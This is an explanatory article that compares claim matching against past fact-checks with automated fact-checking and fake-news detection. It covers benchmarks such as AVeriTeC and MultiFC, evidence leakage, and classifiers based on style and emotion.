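# Detecting previously fact-checked claims, and how it differs from automated fact-checking and fake-news detection

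## Three ways to handle a suspicious post

Fact-checking means finding out whether a public claim is true. Newspapers and book publishers do some of it in-house before they print. Dedicated organisations such as PolitiFact and Snopes in the United States or Full Fact in Britain check claims that are already circulating. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries for the Duke Reporters' Lab, which has tracked the field since 2014. A single claim can take a professional several hours or days to check, according to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021).

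Software can help with a suspicious post in three ways. Automated fact-checking looks for evidence about a claim and predicts a verdict from it. Fake-news detection judges a post or article by signals such as its style, its emotional tone or the way it spreads. Detecting previously fact-checked claims, or claim matching for short, searches published fact-checks for one that already settles the claim.

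### Claims, articles and verdicts

In this field, a claim is a statement about the world that evidence could support or contradict. Guo and colleagues give two examples of statements that don't qualify: "I woke up at 7 am today", because nobody can collect the evidence, and "cubist art is beautiful", because it is a matter of taste.

In a fact-checking article, a fact-checking organisation examines a claim and gives a verdict, such as true, false or half true. For instance, Donald Trump said in a 2020 presidential debate that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs and that Obama and Biden had brought back none. PolitiFact found that manufacturing had gained about 450,000 jobs under Trump before the pandemic and had also gained jobs under Obama and Biden. Its verdict was False.

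Fact-checkers usually rewrite a claim so that it is clear and makes sense on its own, as Shaar, Babulkov and colleagues (2020) point out in *That is a Known Lie*. The claim as it appears in the post, speech or debate is the input claim. The short, rewritten statement that the fact-checking article examines is the verified claim. The word "verified" can mislead, because it only means that someone has checked the claim, and many verified claims are false.

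The European Commission defines misinformation as false or misleading content that people share without meaning harm, and disinformation as false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive, or for economic or political gain. Many researchers, however, write "misinformation" whatever the intent. Intent makes no difference to a fact-checker's verdict, since an honest mistake can be as false as a deliberate lie. "Fake news" has no agreed meaning. *Fake News Detection on Social Media* (Shu, Sliva and colleagues, 2017) reserves it for news articles that are "intentionally and verifiably false", while the Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* avoids the phrase as inadequate and increasingly politicised.

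A trained classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort new items into categories, such as "fake" and "real". A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict words, and developers can adapt it to other tasks. Many systems in this field build on an early language model called BERT. A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that represents a sentence's meaning, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar lists.

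### What goes in and what comes out

Automated fact-checking starts from a claim. Guo and colleagues divide the work into three stages: claim detection picks out statements worth checking, evidence retrieval finds relevant sources, and claim verification judges each claim against those sources. The evidence may come from Wikipedia, web search results or official tables. The simplest output is a label, true or false. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted", because most systems trust the evidence without assessing it, so "true" would only mean that the claim agrees with the source. Many systems add a label for cases with too little information, and some use the graded scales of fact-checking organisations. A full system also produces a justification, which explains how the evidence leads to the verdict.

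Fake-news detection starts from a news item and its surroundings. In Shu and colleagues' formal definition, an article $a$ has a publisher, with features such as a name, web domain and age, and content, such as a headline, text and images. It also has a set of engagements $\mathcal{E}$, each of which records that user $u_i$ spread the article with post $p_i$ at time $t$. The task is to learn a function $\mathcal{F}$ that uses these engagements to assign 1 to fake articles and 0 to all others.

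In practice, the function is usually a trained classifier that returns a score between 0 and 1, and whoever runs it chooses the cut-off. The definition does not include evidence about the article's claims as an input. A developer may add some, and Shu and colleagues mention knowledge bases as one possible aid, but a system can meet the definition without comparing the article with the facts.

Shaar and colleagues define claim matching as ranking a set of verified claims so that those that can help verify an input claim, or part of it, come above those that cannot. Other papers call this task claim retrieval or fact-checked claim detection. Each verified claim belongs to a fact-checking article, so ranking the claims also ranks the articles to read. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the task, a research competition in which contestants had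 to return the ten most relevant claims from an archive for each social media post. The test archive for the cross-language part of the competition held 272,447 fact-checked claims.

A matching system can work without information about whether the claims in its archive are true. Shaar and colleagues collected the verdicts on the claims but left them out of their experiments. The user gets the journalist's verdict only as part of the matched fact-checking article.

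| Task | Input | Resource consulted | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated fact-checking | A claim | Evidence, such as an encyclopedia, web pages or official statistics | A verdict, ideally with a justification |
| Fake-news detection | A post or article with its context: publisher, reshares, replies | Signals learned from items already labelled fake or real | A fake-or-real score |
| Claim matching | An input claim | An archive of fact-checking articles | A ranked list of articles |

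### One post, three results

On 19 December 2021, a Facebook page called "Unknown Facts" published a picture of a jumping shark with the caption "Half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine." The post went on to complain that animals were once more being sacrificed for people. It gave no source and didn't explain what sharks have to do with vaccines. Nguyen (2022) explained the connection for PolitiFact in *COVID-19 vaccines won’t lead to the deaths of a half million sharks*. Shark liver is rich in squalene, an oily compound that some vaccines contain because it strengthens the immune response. Nguyen rated the claim False on 7 January 2022.

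An automated fact-checking system would take in only the sentence about half a million sharks, leaving out the picture, the name of the page and the line about sacrifice. It would then look for documents relevant to that sentence. It might find sources such as those Nguyen used, which include the World Health Organization's tracker of COVID-19 vaccines and the American regulator's fact sheets for the vaccines in use. At best it would return "refuted", with a justification similar to Nguyen's finding that none of the nine vaccines Nguyen counted as approved anywhere in the world contained squalene. It might instead return "not enough information", because no source stated before the fact-check that making the vaccines would not kill sharks, as Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) observe of this claim in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*.

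A fake-news detector would take in everything the other system discarded: both lines of text, the leaping shark, the page and its history, and which accounts shared the post and when. Without checking any facts about squalene, it would return a number, perhaps 0.8, which its operator might read as "probably fake". Strictly, the post doesn't meet Shu and colleagues' definition of fake news, because it isn't a news article and nobody has shown that the page meant to deceive. But researchers also apply the same techniques to ordinary social media posts.

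A matching system would compare the text of the post with the archive. Snopes had already examined the rumour that a coronavirus vaccine would lead to the deaths of as many as 550,000 wild sharks. EURECOM's *CIMPLE Explorer*, a database of fact-checks, dates the Snopes article to 9 October 2020, more than fourteen months before the post. A good system should therefore have put that article at or near the top of its list on the day the post appeared.

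The user would have learned where the number came from. Shark Allies, a conservation group, had used the amount of squalene in a dose of existing vaccines to estimate how many sharks it would take to supply everyone on Earth. The estimate assumed that the vaccine would need squalene and that all of it would come from sharks. The group's director told Snopes that the reporting was a "big misunderstanding".

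A search of the archive today would turn up more. Nguyen's article would probably come first, since it examines the post's exact sentence. The Snopes article would come next. Lower down, there might be a piece by 13News Now, a local broadcaster, on the use of shark squalene in the vaccines then under development. An article from Science Feedback could easily appear too. It shares the words "squalene" and "vaccines" with the Snopes article, but it examines the claim that squalene in vaccines causes autoimmune diseases and Gulf War syndrome, so it doesn't help check the number of sharks.

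The list doesn't include a verdict on the post itself. EURECOM's database, which uses its own rating scale, labels the Snopes article "uncertain", whereas PolitiFact rated the later post False. Someone still has to read the articles and decide which, if any, shows whether the post is true.

### How the tasks relate

Researchers disagree about how to divide these tasks. In *Article Reranking by Memory-Enhanced Key Sentence Matching for Detecting Previously Fact-Checked Claims*, Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2021) describe two established lines of work against false information. Automated fact-checking retrieves factual information and uses it to judge the claim. Fake-news detection often relies on non-factual signals, such as style, emotion, source credibility, user responses and the network through which a post spreads. They argue that both focus mainly on new claims and leave out already fact-checked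 claims that keep spreading. They present claim matching as a new line of work that fills this gap.

This division works well when it separates the methods by what they consult, but less well when it separates them by the age of the claim. The age distinction describes what researchers had in mind more than what the methods can do. Anyone can run an automated fact-checker or a fake-news detector on a claim that is years old, although this would ignore an answer that a journalist has already worked out.

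Other papers divide the field differently. *Fake News Early Detection* (2019) groups methods by whether they examine the content of the news or its propagation, and counts knowledge, like style, as a way of representing content. This makes comparing an article with known facts a branch of fake-news detection. Shaar and colleagues do nearly the reverse in their survey of earlier work, where they list studies of how social media users react to a claim as one direction within automatic fact-checking. A paper's title is thus a poor guide to its method, and it is safer to look at the system's input and the other information it uses.

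Shaar and colleagues also place claim matching differently from Sheng and colleagues. They adopt a pipeline from earlier research, in which a claim passes through four steps:

1. Decide whether the claim is worth checking.
2. Search for a similar claim that fact-checkers have already examined.
3. Retrieve evidence about the claim.
4. Judge whether the claim is true.

Here claim matching is a step inside fact-checking. A good match at step 2 can make steps 3 and 4 unnecessary, which would take a journalist hours. Guo and colleagues' framework has no such step, and a claim goes straight from detection to the search for evidence. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (Nakov, Corney and colleagues, 2021) keeps the search of the archive as a separate step, but also counts it, along with checking a claim against Wikipedia, among the explainable ways of verifying a claim, because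 both rely on a trusted source that a person can inspect.

The two accounts are compatible, since Sheng and colleagues classify research and Shaar and colleagues put tasks in the order someone would do them. That order is more useful to someone checking a post, because searching an archive is quick and little is lost if the search finds nothing.

Fake-news detection has no step of its own in the pipeline, but its signals can be used at step 1. Guo and colleagues describe systems that use the number of likes and reposts to identify rumours. Nakov and colleagues report that Facebook combined users' flags with the content of replies to predict which posts contained false information, and so which claims needed checking. The shark post reached PolitiFact with a flag from Facebook's programme against false news. By then, a search at step 2 would have found the Snopes article. If no fact-checker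 has yet examined a claim, the search finds nothing, and a correct verdict depends on whether steps 3 and 4 can find evidence and draw the right conclusion from it.

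## Checking a new claim against evidence

When a search of past fact-checks finds no match, someone has to check the claim from scratch. Automated fact-checking systems try to do this, and they get many claims right. But researchers mostly test them on claims that journalists have already checked, so a system may be finding the journalist's answer instead of checking the claim itself.

### The procedure, step by step

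Automated fact-checking starts with choosing which claims to check. Guo and colleagues contrast "over six million Americans had COVID-19 in January", which the public would want checked, with "water is wet". Some programs label each sentence as worth checking or not. Others rank the sentences of a speech so that a fact-checker can start with those most worth checking. Both kinds are trained on people's opinions about what matters, which differ between groups and change over time.

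The next step is to search for evidence. Some early systems skipped this step and judged a claim by its wording alone, so they could miss a well-written falsehood. Most later systems search a source their developers have chosen to trust. Searching for the claim's own words is often not enough. For example, in November 2020 the American congressman Morgan Griffith claimed that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse gas emissions in previous years. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) breaks this claim into three questions: how much did the country emit in 2007, when did emissions drop, and did they rise after 2017? According to the answers, the country emitted 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 and 6,472 million in 2017, and its carbon dioxide emissions then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018.

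The system then predicts a verdict from the claim and the evidence. Griffith's claim fits the first two answers but is hard to reconcile with the third, so neither "supported" nor "refuted" describes it well. Its label is "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking".

The last step is to justify the verdict. A program can highlight the passages that most influenced its verdict, derive the verdict by explicit logical rules, or write a summary in prose. A convincing explanation may still misdescribe how the program reached its verdict, so Guo and colleagues treat plausibility and faithfulness as separate qualities. In 2026 the organisers of CheckThat!, a yearly competition in this field, added a more ambitious version of this step, in which a system must write a whole fact-checking article from a claim, its verdict and the evidence. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues,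 2026) reports that language models write much worse articles than experts do, mainly because the models fail to build a coherent argument from the evidence.

A single language model can now run most of the procedure. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which the model first splits a complex claim into smaller ones. Google Search then supplies the title and snippet of the top result for the whole claim. The model condenses these into evidence, then writes a justification and a verdict.

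### From Wikipedia sentences to real claims

The FEVER dataset, which Thorne and colleagues released in 2018, established the standard pipeline for verifying claims, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026). People wrote the claims specifically for the dataset, using Wikipedia articles, and the evidence comes from Wikipedia too. For example, a system can refute the false claim "Telemundo is an English-language television network" by finding a passage that describes Telemundo as a Spanish-language network. Because the writers started from an article, there is almost always one that settles the claim, which real fact-checkers can't count on.

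*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) used 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. One annotator rewrote each claim so that it made sense on its own. A second wrote questions about the claim, answered them from the web with the fact-checking article as a guide, and chose a verdict. A third chose a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If the two verdicts differed, further annotators repeated the work, and the claim was dropped if they also disagreed. All the evidence was meant to have been on the web before the claim appeared there.

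In 2024 the team ran a competition on these claims and some newer ones. To spare contestants the cost of a search engine, the organisers supplied a collection of web documents for each claim, 955 on average. A system earned credit for a claim only if its verdict was right and its evidence resembled the annotators'. Let $a_1,\dots,a_n$ be the annotators' question-answer pairs for a claim. The scorer matches each $a_i$ with a different pair, $s_{m(i)}$, from the system's first ten. The evidence score is

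$$u=\max_m\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{METEOR}(s_{m(i)},a_i)$$

METEOR measures how closely the words of two texts match, and the maximum selects the matching $m$ that gives the highest score. If the system supplied too few pairs, the annotators' unmatched pairs count as 0. If $u$ was below 0.25, the system got no credit for that claim, regardless of its verdict.

The winning team scored 63%, compared with 11% for the organisers' simple system. It earned credit on 73% of refuted claims and 64% of supported ones, but on only 19% of those with conflicting evidence and 12% of those with too little. Another team stopped its system from using the two rarer labels because its language model predicted them too often.

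Matching words turned out to be a poor way to score evidence. When people rated a sample by hand, their ratings had almost no correlation with the evidence score. One system's evidence contradicted the annotators' evidence by giving different numbers, but it scored highly because the wording was similar.

For the 2025 competition, the organisers therefore had a language model judge how much of the annotators' evidence each system had found. They also required open models, which anyone can download (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025). The best system scored 33% on 1,000 unseen claims, according to its developers' paper, *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025). Under the old measure, it scored 41%. The rules and claims had also changed, so the fall from 63% doesn't mean that the technology got worse. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) has since extended the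 series to claims that combine pictures with text.

### Language models with web search

Several evaluations from 2025 show what outside evidence adds to a language model. Three of them tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. *ClaimCheck* used 500 AVeriTeC claims. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues) used 6,137 PolitiFact claims and asked models to give each claim one of PolitiFact's six ratings. *XFACTA* (Xiao, Han and colleagues) used 240 posts from X with pictures, half real and half fake.

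| Evaluation | Measure | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ClaimCheck* | Accuracy | 53.2% | 72.4% |
| DeVerna and colleagues | Macro-F1 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Accuracy | 70.8% | 87.1% |

For each label, precision $P$ is the share of the system's uses of that label that are correct. Recall $R$ is the share of claims with that true label that the system labels correctly. F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all labels, so a rare rating counts as much as a common one.

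The scores in the AVeriTeC row are less impressive than they look because fact-checkers mostly pick false claims, and 61% of these 500 are labelled "refuted". A program that always answered "refuted" would have beaten GPT-4o without evidence. Adding evidence raised GPT-4o's score by about eleven points. The best system in the comparison, built on the open model Llama 3.1, reached 75.2%.

Search doesn't help every model. DeVerna and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly worse with search (0.27) than without it (0.32), and it almost never cited a web page. Of the four models that reason at length before answering, three beat their ordinary counterparts by an average of 0.06, and the fourth did slightly worse. Without search, a model may decline to answer. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested five models on 61,514 claims. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 73.3% and gave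 no verdict on 43.0% of the claims.

Xiao and colleagues collected posts from January 2024 or later, after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so the model could not have memorised the events. Searching for a post's text raised the model's accuracy on real posts from 50.8% to 97.5% but lowered it on fake posts from 90.8% to 76.7%. The researchers attribute the drop to authentic pictures taken from other events, which a text search cannot expose. That probably accounts for much of the drop, but fake posts are also harder to check because an invented event may not leave the reports that a real event usually does.

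All these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well score higher, but better reasoning only helps if there is evidence to reason from.

### When nothing contradicts a false claim

The claim that COVID-19 vaccine manufacturers were about to kill half a million sharks shows why evidence against a false claim can be hard to find. Credible news outlets would probably have reported such a plan, but nobody had any reason to report that there wasn't one.

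Glockner and colleagues call evidence global counter-evidence if it completely rules out a claim, whatever the claimant's reasons for making it. For example, an interview transcript of Florida governor Ron DeSantis answering a question about the coronavirus refutes the claim that nobody ever asked him about it. Global counter-evidence also refutes FEVER's claim about Telemundo.

PolitiFact refuted the shark claim by attacking its premise, that the vaccines contained squalene from shark liver. A list of vaccine ingredients shows that the premise is false, but it doesn't mention sharks, so it counts against the claim only for someone who knows that the claim came from the squalene story. Glockner and colleagues call this extra knowledge the source guarantee, meaning the assurance that a piece of evidence is the claimant's reason for the claim, or refers to it.

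In another of their examples, the false claim was that people in Holland were protesting against COVID-19 measures, when the protest was about gas extraction. A news report about a gas protest contradicts this claim only once a fact-checker has established that both concern the same protest, since the country could have had protests about each.

To find out how common such cases are, Glockner and colleagues read the fact-checking articles for 100 misinformation claims, 50 from PolitiFact and 50 from Snopes. Half the claims came from before 2019 and half from 2020 and 2021. They set aside 25 that no text-based system could handle, such as fake web pages and manipulated photographs. For the other 75, they recorded the main way the fact-checker had refuted the claim.

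| How the fact-checker refuted the claim | Claims | Source guarantee needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against the reasoning behind it | 35 | Yes |
| Showing that it came from a source without credibility, such as satire | 14 | Yes |
| Global counter-evidence | 20 | No |
| Pointing out that no trusted evidence supports it | 5 | No |
| Expert statements alone | 1 | No |

Of the 75 refutations, 49, or about two thirds, depended on the source guarantee, and only 20 used global counter-evidence. The sample is small and comes from two American organisations. Sorting the claims also took judgement because a fact-checker may use several strategies at once, though two of the authors agreed on nine out of ten claims in a trial run. Even if the true share were much lower, any system that only looks for contradictions would have a serious gap.

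Fact-checkers cannot tell from a claim's wording which kind of evidence will settle it. The claim that 90% of rural women in Morocco are illiterate could not be checked against official statistics, because no comparable ones existed. Fact-checkers instead refuted it by tracing the figure to a decade-old document from USAID, the American aid agency.

A system that searches by the content of a claim cannot recognise an ingredients list as relevant here until it connects the claim with squalene, and the claim does not state that connection. A current language model may search for squalene unprompted, since facts about shark liver and squalene are common in training data, but it would still be guessing at the claimant's reasons. For the Dutch protest, background knowledge would not establish which event the claimant had in mind.

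Finding the claimant's source is a more direct answer. In one of the 2026 CheckThat! tasks, a system receives a social media post that mentions a scientific paper without linking to it, such as "Stanford study shows that vaccines don't work", and has to find the paper. A fact-checker can then compare the post with what the paper found. Struß and colleagues justify the task partly because many false claims lack counter-evidence. This approach won't help with a post like the one about sharks, which mentioned no source.

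AVeriTeC avoids the difficulty without solving it. When the organisers of the 2024 competition assembled documents for each claim, they used the annotators' questions and answers as search queries, and found that they needed these to retrieve good evidence. The annotators had access to the fact-checking article, so most contestants' systems were searching a collection selected partly on the basis of a journalist's reasoning.

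A system can also return the right verdict without any counter-evidence, because "refuted" is usually a good guess. In the organisers' hand-rated sample, the systems answered "refuted" in 60% of the cases where raters thought the retrieved evidence was not enough for a verdict.

### Leaked evidence

Once a fact-checker publishes an article about a claim, counter-evidence exists. Other fact-checkers may examine the same claim, newspapers report the verdict, and people copy it onto social media. Glockner and colleagues call evidence "leaked" if it exists only because someone has already checked the claim. A test that includes leaked evidence can't show how well a system would check a new claim.

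Researchers have checked the MultiFC dataset for leaks, meaning evidence that gives away a claim's verdict. Augenstein and colleagues published the dataset in 2019, with 36,534 claims, verdicts from 26 fact-checking organisations, and snippets that Google Search returned for each claim. For the false claim that the country singer Merle Haggard left his entire estate to an LGBT group, the evidence includes a Pinterest snippet that attributes the story to "fake news reports".

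Glockner and colleagues took the 16,244 claims in MultiFC with misinformation verdicts and automatically searched their snippets for fact-checkers' web addresses and for words such as "hoax" and "debunk". They found leaked evidence for 69.7% of the claims. They then read the snippets for 100 of these flagged claims and confirmed leaks in 97. They also read the snippets for 100 unflagged claims and found leaks in 32, so the true share is probably higher than 69.7%. Only 15 of these 100 unflagged claims had any refuting evidence that didn't come from a leak.

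The researchers then tested whether a trained system would exploit the leaks. They trained BERT, an early language model, to predict a claim's rating from the claim and its snippets, and scored it separately on test claims with and without leaks. On PolitiFact claims, it reached a micro-F1 of 59.3 with leaks and 25.9 without. Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all labels, and with one rating per claim it is close to the percentage of correct answers. Always choosing the most common of the six ratings would have been correct for about 22% of the claims without leaks.

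As the researchers point out, this comparison is flawed because the two groups contain different claims, with a different mix of verdicts. That difference alone can produce a gap in scores, as the Snopes results show. The model scored 68.7 on Snopes claims with leaks and 57.2 on those without, a similar but smaller gap. However, 73% of the claims with leaks had the verdict "false", against 56% of the others, so a program that always answered "false" would have produced an even larger gap.

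As a control, Glockner and colleagues took claims that had both leaked and other snippets and tested a model that saw only the snippets, once with each kind. On 2,103 PolitiFact claims, the model scored 57.9 with the leaked snippets and 25.8 with the others. The mix of verdicts doesn't explain this gap, because the claims and their verdicts were the same in both tests. On Snopes, the scores were 66.0 and 61.6, and macro-F1 hardly changed, so the evidence for a large effect comes only from PolitiFact.

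The model was trained on data full of leaks, so it may have learned to make little use of other evidence. A model trained without leaks might get more out of the remaining snippets, but they may not have contained much useful information. On most of PolitiFact's six ratings, a model given only the claims did better than the snippet model did with unleaked evidence.

An automated checker that does well on old claims may therefore be using earlier fact-checks without the user knowing. Language models with web search do use them. In tests by DeVerna and colleagues, 46% of the answers from GPT-4o with search linked to the PolitiFact article the test claim came from. This helps someone checking an old claim, and the link at least shows where the answer came from. But the model is then effectively doing claim matching, so the 0.76 in the table above is a poor guide to how it would handle a claim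 that no journalist has examined. The researchers did not test breaking news.

In another test, the models received existing fact-checks directly. For each claim, a search retrieved the most similar summaries from a database of PolitiFact articles, each with its verdict. The right summary was among the first six for 98% of the claims. With these summaries, GPT-4o scored 0.90 without web search and 0.92 with it. Nearly all of the improvement over its original score of 0.26 came from finding an existing fact-check.

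### Restricting evidence by date

One remedy is to admit only documents older than the claim, but this is hard to enforce. AVeriTeC was designed to exclude later documents, yet after the 2024 competition had begun, the organisers' collection turned out to contain fact-checking articles about some of the claims. The organisers have since released a version without those articles.

In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) looked for the publication date of every page in AVeriTeC's evidence. Of the 2,232 answers that they could date from the page itself, 18.8% came from pages published after the claim. They also tested Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on 2,513 claims. It judged 84.4% correctly with all the evidence and 78.2% with only the evidence that they could place before the claim. Both tests excluded fact-checking sites, so the difference comes from other later pages.

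Hindsight explains at most part of that difference. For 54% of the claims, they found no evidence with an early enough date, so the model had to answer without any. On the remaining claims the gap was 3.1 points, which they treat as an upper limit on what hindsight contributed. On a second dataset, QuanTemp++, the search had returned very little later evidence, and the gap disappeared. These effects are far smaller than the one in MultiFC, but the comparison is unfair because MultiFC's leaks often came directly from fact-checking sites.

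Filtering by date can't remove what a model learned in training. To check for this, Lu and Setiawan gave Qwen3-14B claims without any evidence, first as written and then with placeholders for names, places and dates. Overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, but the share of true claims that the model classified as true fell from 42% to 13%. Its verdict on the claim that Kanye West was running for president in 2020 changed from certainly true to certainly false when placeholders replaced the names.

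Removing names also removes information, so a fall in the model's acceptance of true claims doesn't by itself prove that it had memorised the outcomes. The researchers therefore repeated the test on GPT-2-XL, whose training data ended in 2017, before nearly all of the claims were made. Its acceptance of true claims rose. GPT-2-XL is a much weaker model and not an ideal comparison, but a second recent model, phi-4, showed the same fall as Qwen, which leaves memorisation as the most likely explanation.

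Testing a model on recent claims, as Xiao and colleagues did, helps prevent it from answering from memory, but it can still find published corrections by searching. Journalists or X's users had already flagged the fake posts in their dataset. The researchers blocked the websites they had used to compile it, but other sites could have repeated the corrections. Such leaks can't have helped GPT-4o much here, since its accuracy on fake posts fell when it searched. A date filter on a live search engine isn't a reliable safeguard either. Lu and Setiawan cite 2026 work by El Lahib and colleagues which found that such filters still let later pages through.

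Some new datasets don't try to restrict the evidence. *MMM-Fact* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) contains 125,449 fact-checked statements and takes its evidence from sentences in the fact-checking articles themselves. GPT-4 scored an F1 of 0.776 on the statements with the fewest pieces of evidence and 0.694 on those with the most. These scores measure how well a model can follow a journalist's finished argument, which is much easier than finding one.

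Leakage has thus persisted despite the move to real claims and stronger models, although its size varies greatly from one test to another. Lu and Setiawan note that nobody has yet measured, across many datasets, how often good evidence exists before a false claim starts to spread. If it seldom does, that limits how well any system relying on the evidence available at the time can perform.

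## Judging a post by its style, emotion and spread

A fake-news detector scores a post using patterns that are common among false stories. People who make up stories tend to write in a certain way, readers tend to react in a certain way, and false stories tend to spread faster than true ones. The detector needs no evidence about the claim itself, so it can score a false post before anyone has published anything that contradicts it. However, patterns found across thousands of false posts may not hold for an individual post.

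### Style

Przybyła (2020), in *Capturing the Style of Fake News*, argues that fake news websites favour informal, sensational and emotional language because they are designed more to attract attention for quick profit or political gain than to build a loyal readership. To test whether a program could recognise this style, Przybyła collected 103,219 pages from 223 American websites. PolitiFact had listed 205 of them as fake news or as impostors of real outlets. The other 18 were outlets that more people trusted than distrusted in a Pew Research Center study. Each page took its website's label, and the two labels were about equally common.

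Przybyła's program turns a page into numbers. It counts the sentences, works out the average length of sentences and words, and finds the share of words in capitals. It also counts sequences of one to three parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by a noun, which capture how the writer builds sentences without revealing the topic. Finally, it counts words from 182 categories in a dictionary called the General Inquirer, which Przybyła enlarged from 8,640 words to 34,293 by adding similar words. This gives 39,235 numbers per page. The program keeps fewer than 5% of them, $x_1,\dots,x_k$, dropping those that have almost no correlation with the labels. It then learns a weight $w_i$ for each and calculates

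$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0+w_1x_1+\cdots+w_kx_k)}}$$

A page that scores above 0.5 counts as non-credible. In one sample article, words such as "idiots" and "outrage" pushed the score up.

Przybyła avoided counting individual words and phrases because a classifier that uses them can do well by recognising a page's topic or publisher rather than its style. In this collection, the unreliable sites wrote more about immigration and Donald Trump's rivals, while the trusted ones wrote more about cinema and sport. Some pages also named their own website.

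Przybyła measured this effect by comparing four classifiers in three tests. The first used random pages that the classifiers had not trained on, the second used pages on new topics, and the third used pages from new websites.

| Classifier | Random pages | New topics | New websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style measurements | 92.7% | 91.7% | 81.0% |
| Neural network that averages sentence scores | 89.9% | 89.2% | 82.5% |
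| Word and phrase counts | 99.1% | 98.9% | 70.8% |
| BERT | 99.8% | 99.7% | 79.6% |

BERT appears almost perfect when tested on websites it was trained on, but it is less accurate on new ones. The last column matters most in practice because fake news sites come and go. Fewer than a quarter of those on PolitiFact's 2017 list were still active in 2019. An accuracy of 81% is well above the 51% that a program would get by always answering "non-credible". But the collection has only 18 trusted outlets, so it is hard to know how the classifier would label a trustworthy outlet with an unusual style.

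More seriously, each article takes its label from its website, so an accurate article on an unreliable site counts as non-credible, and an error in a trusted newspaper counts as credible. One of the impostor sites, The Times Mexico, mixed invented stories such as "Leaked Audio: Mexican President Agrees to Pay For Wall" with articles copied from reputable outlets. The classifier gave the site a low average score, as if it were credible, and gave high scores to Fox News and TheBlaze, which were on the trusted list. The 81% therefore measures how well style identifies the kind of website, not whether an article is true.

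In *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2018) tested style-based detection on 1,627 articles that BuzzFeed journalists had fact-checked, drawn from nine political publishers. Style separated hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided) articles from mainstream ones with an F1 of 0.78. For fake news the F1 was only 0.46, and the researchers concluded that style-based detection of it does not work. Of the 299 fake articles, 97% were also hyperpartisan, so a classifier that recognises partisan writing will catch many fake articles, but it will also flag many accurate partisan ones.

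Some later work has accepted this substitution. One test in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) uses 60,235 articles and labels them non-credible if their publisher is hyperpartisan, whether left or right. *Variation between Credible and Non-Credible News Across Topics* (2024) calls the results of classifiers with style features "lacklustre" and suggests that the classifiers may be responding to differences in genre or subject.

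A false claim can also be written in a sober tone. "Half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine" has no capitals for emphasis, insults or exclamation marks, and could have been a newspaper headline. But a true report of a massacre is bound to contain emotional words.

Language models make this problem worse. Anyone can now use one to rewrite an angry post in the tone of a news agency in a few seconds, which used to take a competent writer. The rewrite would remove the insults and capital letters that raise a score like Przybyła's, but the claim would still be false. Przybyła had already warned that misleading sites might come to match real outlets in quality and style.

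*The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) describes several proposals to detect machine-generated fake news by how its style differs from human writing. Even a perfect detector of this kind could only determine whether a machine wrote the text, not whether the text is true, since an honest journalist may use a language model to tidy up an accurate report and a liar may write without one.

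### Emotion

The simplest emotional signal is the ratio of negative to positive words in a post, which Ajao and colleagues (2019) gave to a classifier. In *Mining Dual Emotion for Fake News Detection*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared this ratio with a much larger set of features drawn from both the post and its replies. They included the replies because they reasoned that fake news often spreads by stirring up readers, whose feelings may differ from those the post expresses.

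Two examples come from the Chinese platform Weibo. A false post about a massacre during a house demolition was angry, and so were the replies. Another false post celebrated the resignation of Japan's prime minister, and people replying were angry with whoever had posted it.

Zhang and colleagues describe the emotion of a text with five kinds of features. A ready-made classifier estimates the probability of each emotion. Emotion dictionaries supply a score for each emotion and a second score weighted by intensity, so "ecstatic" counts more than "joyful". The fourth kind is a score for how positive or negative the whole text is, and the fifth includes counts of emoticons, question marks and personal pronouns.

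The dictionary score takes account of nearby words. If a word $t$ belongs to the list for emotion $e$, and the text has $L$ words, then

$$s(t,e)=\frac{\text{neg}(t)\cdot\text{deg}(t)}{L}$$

Here $\text{neg}(t)$ is −1 if one of the two words before $t$ is a negation such as "not", and $\text{deg}(t)$ reflects any degree word, such as "very". In "I am not very joyful today", "joyful" gets a happiness score of $-1\times2/6=-1/3$. The text's score is the sum of its words' scores.

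The features of a post form a list of numbers, $p$. The program makes a similar list for each of the first 100 replies and combines these lists in two ways, by taking the average $\bar r$ and the maximum $r^{\max}$ of each feature. The classifier then receives

$$\left(p,\;\bar r,\;r^{\max},\;p-\bar r,\;p-r^{\max}\right)$$

Zhang and colleagues call the two differences the emotion gap. The differences add no information to the first three parts, but with them the classifier doesn't have to learn the comparison itself.

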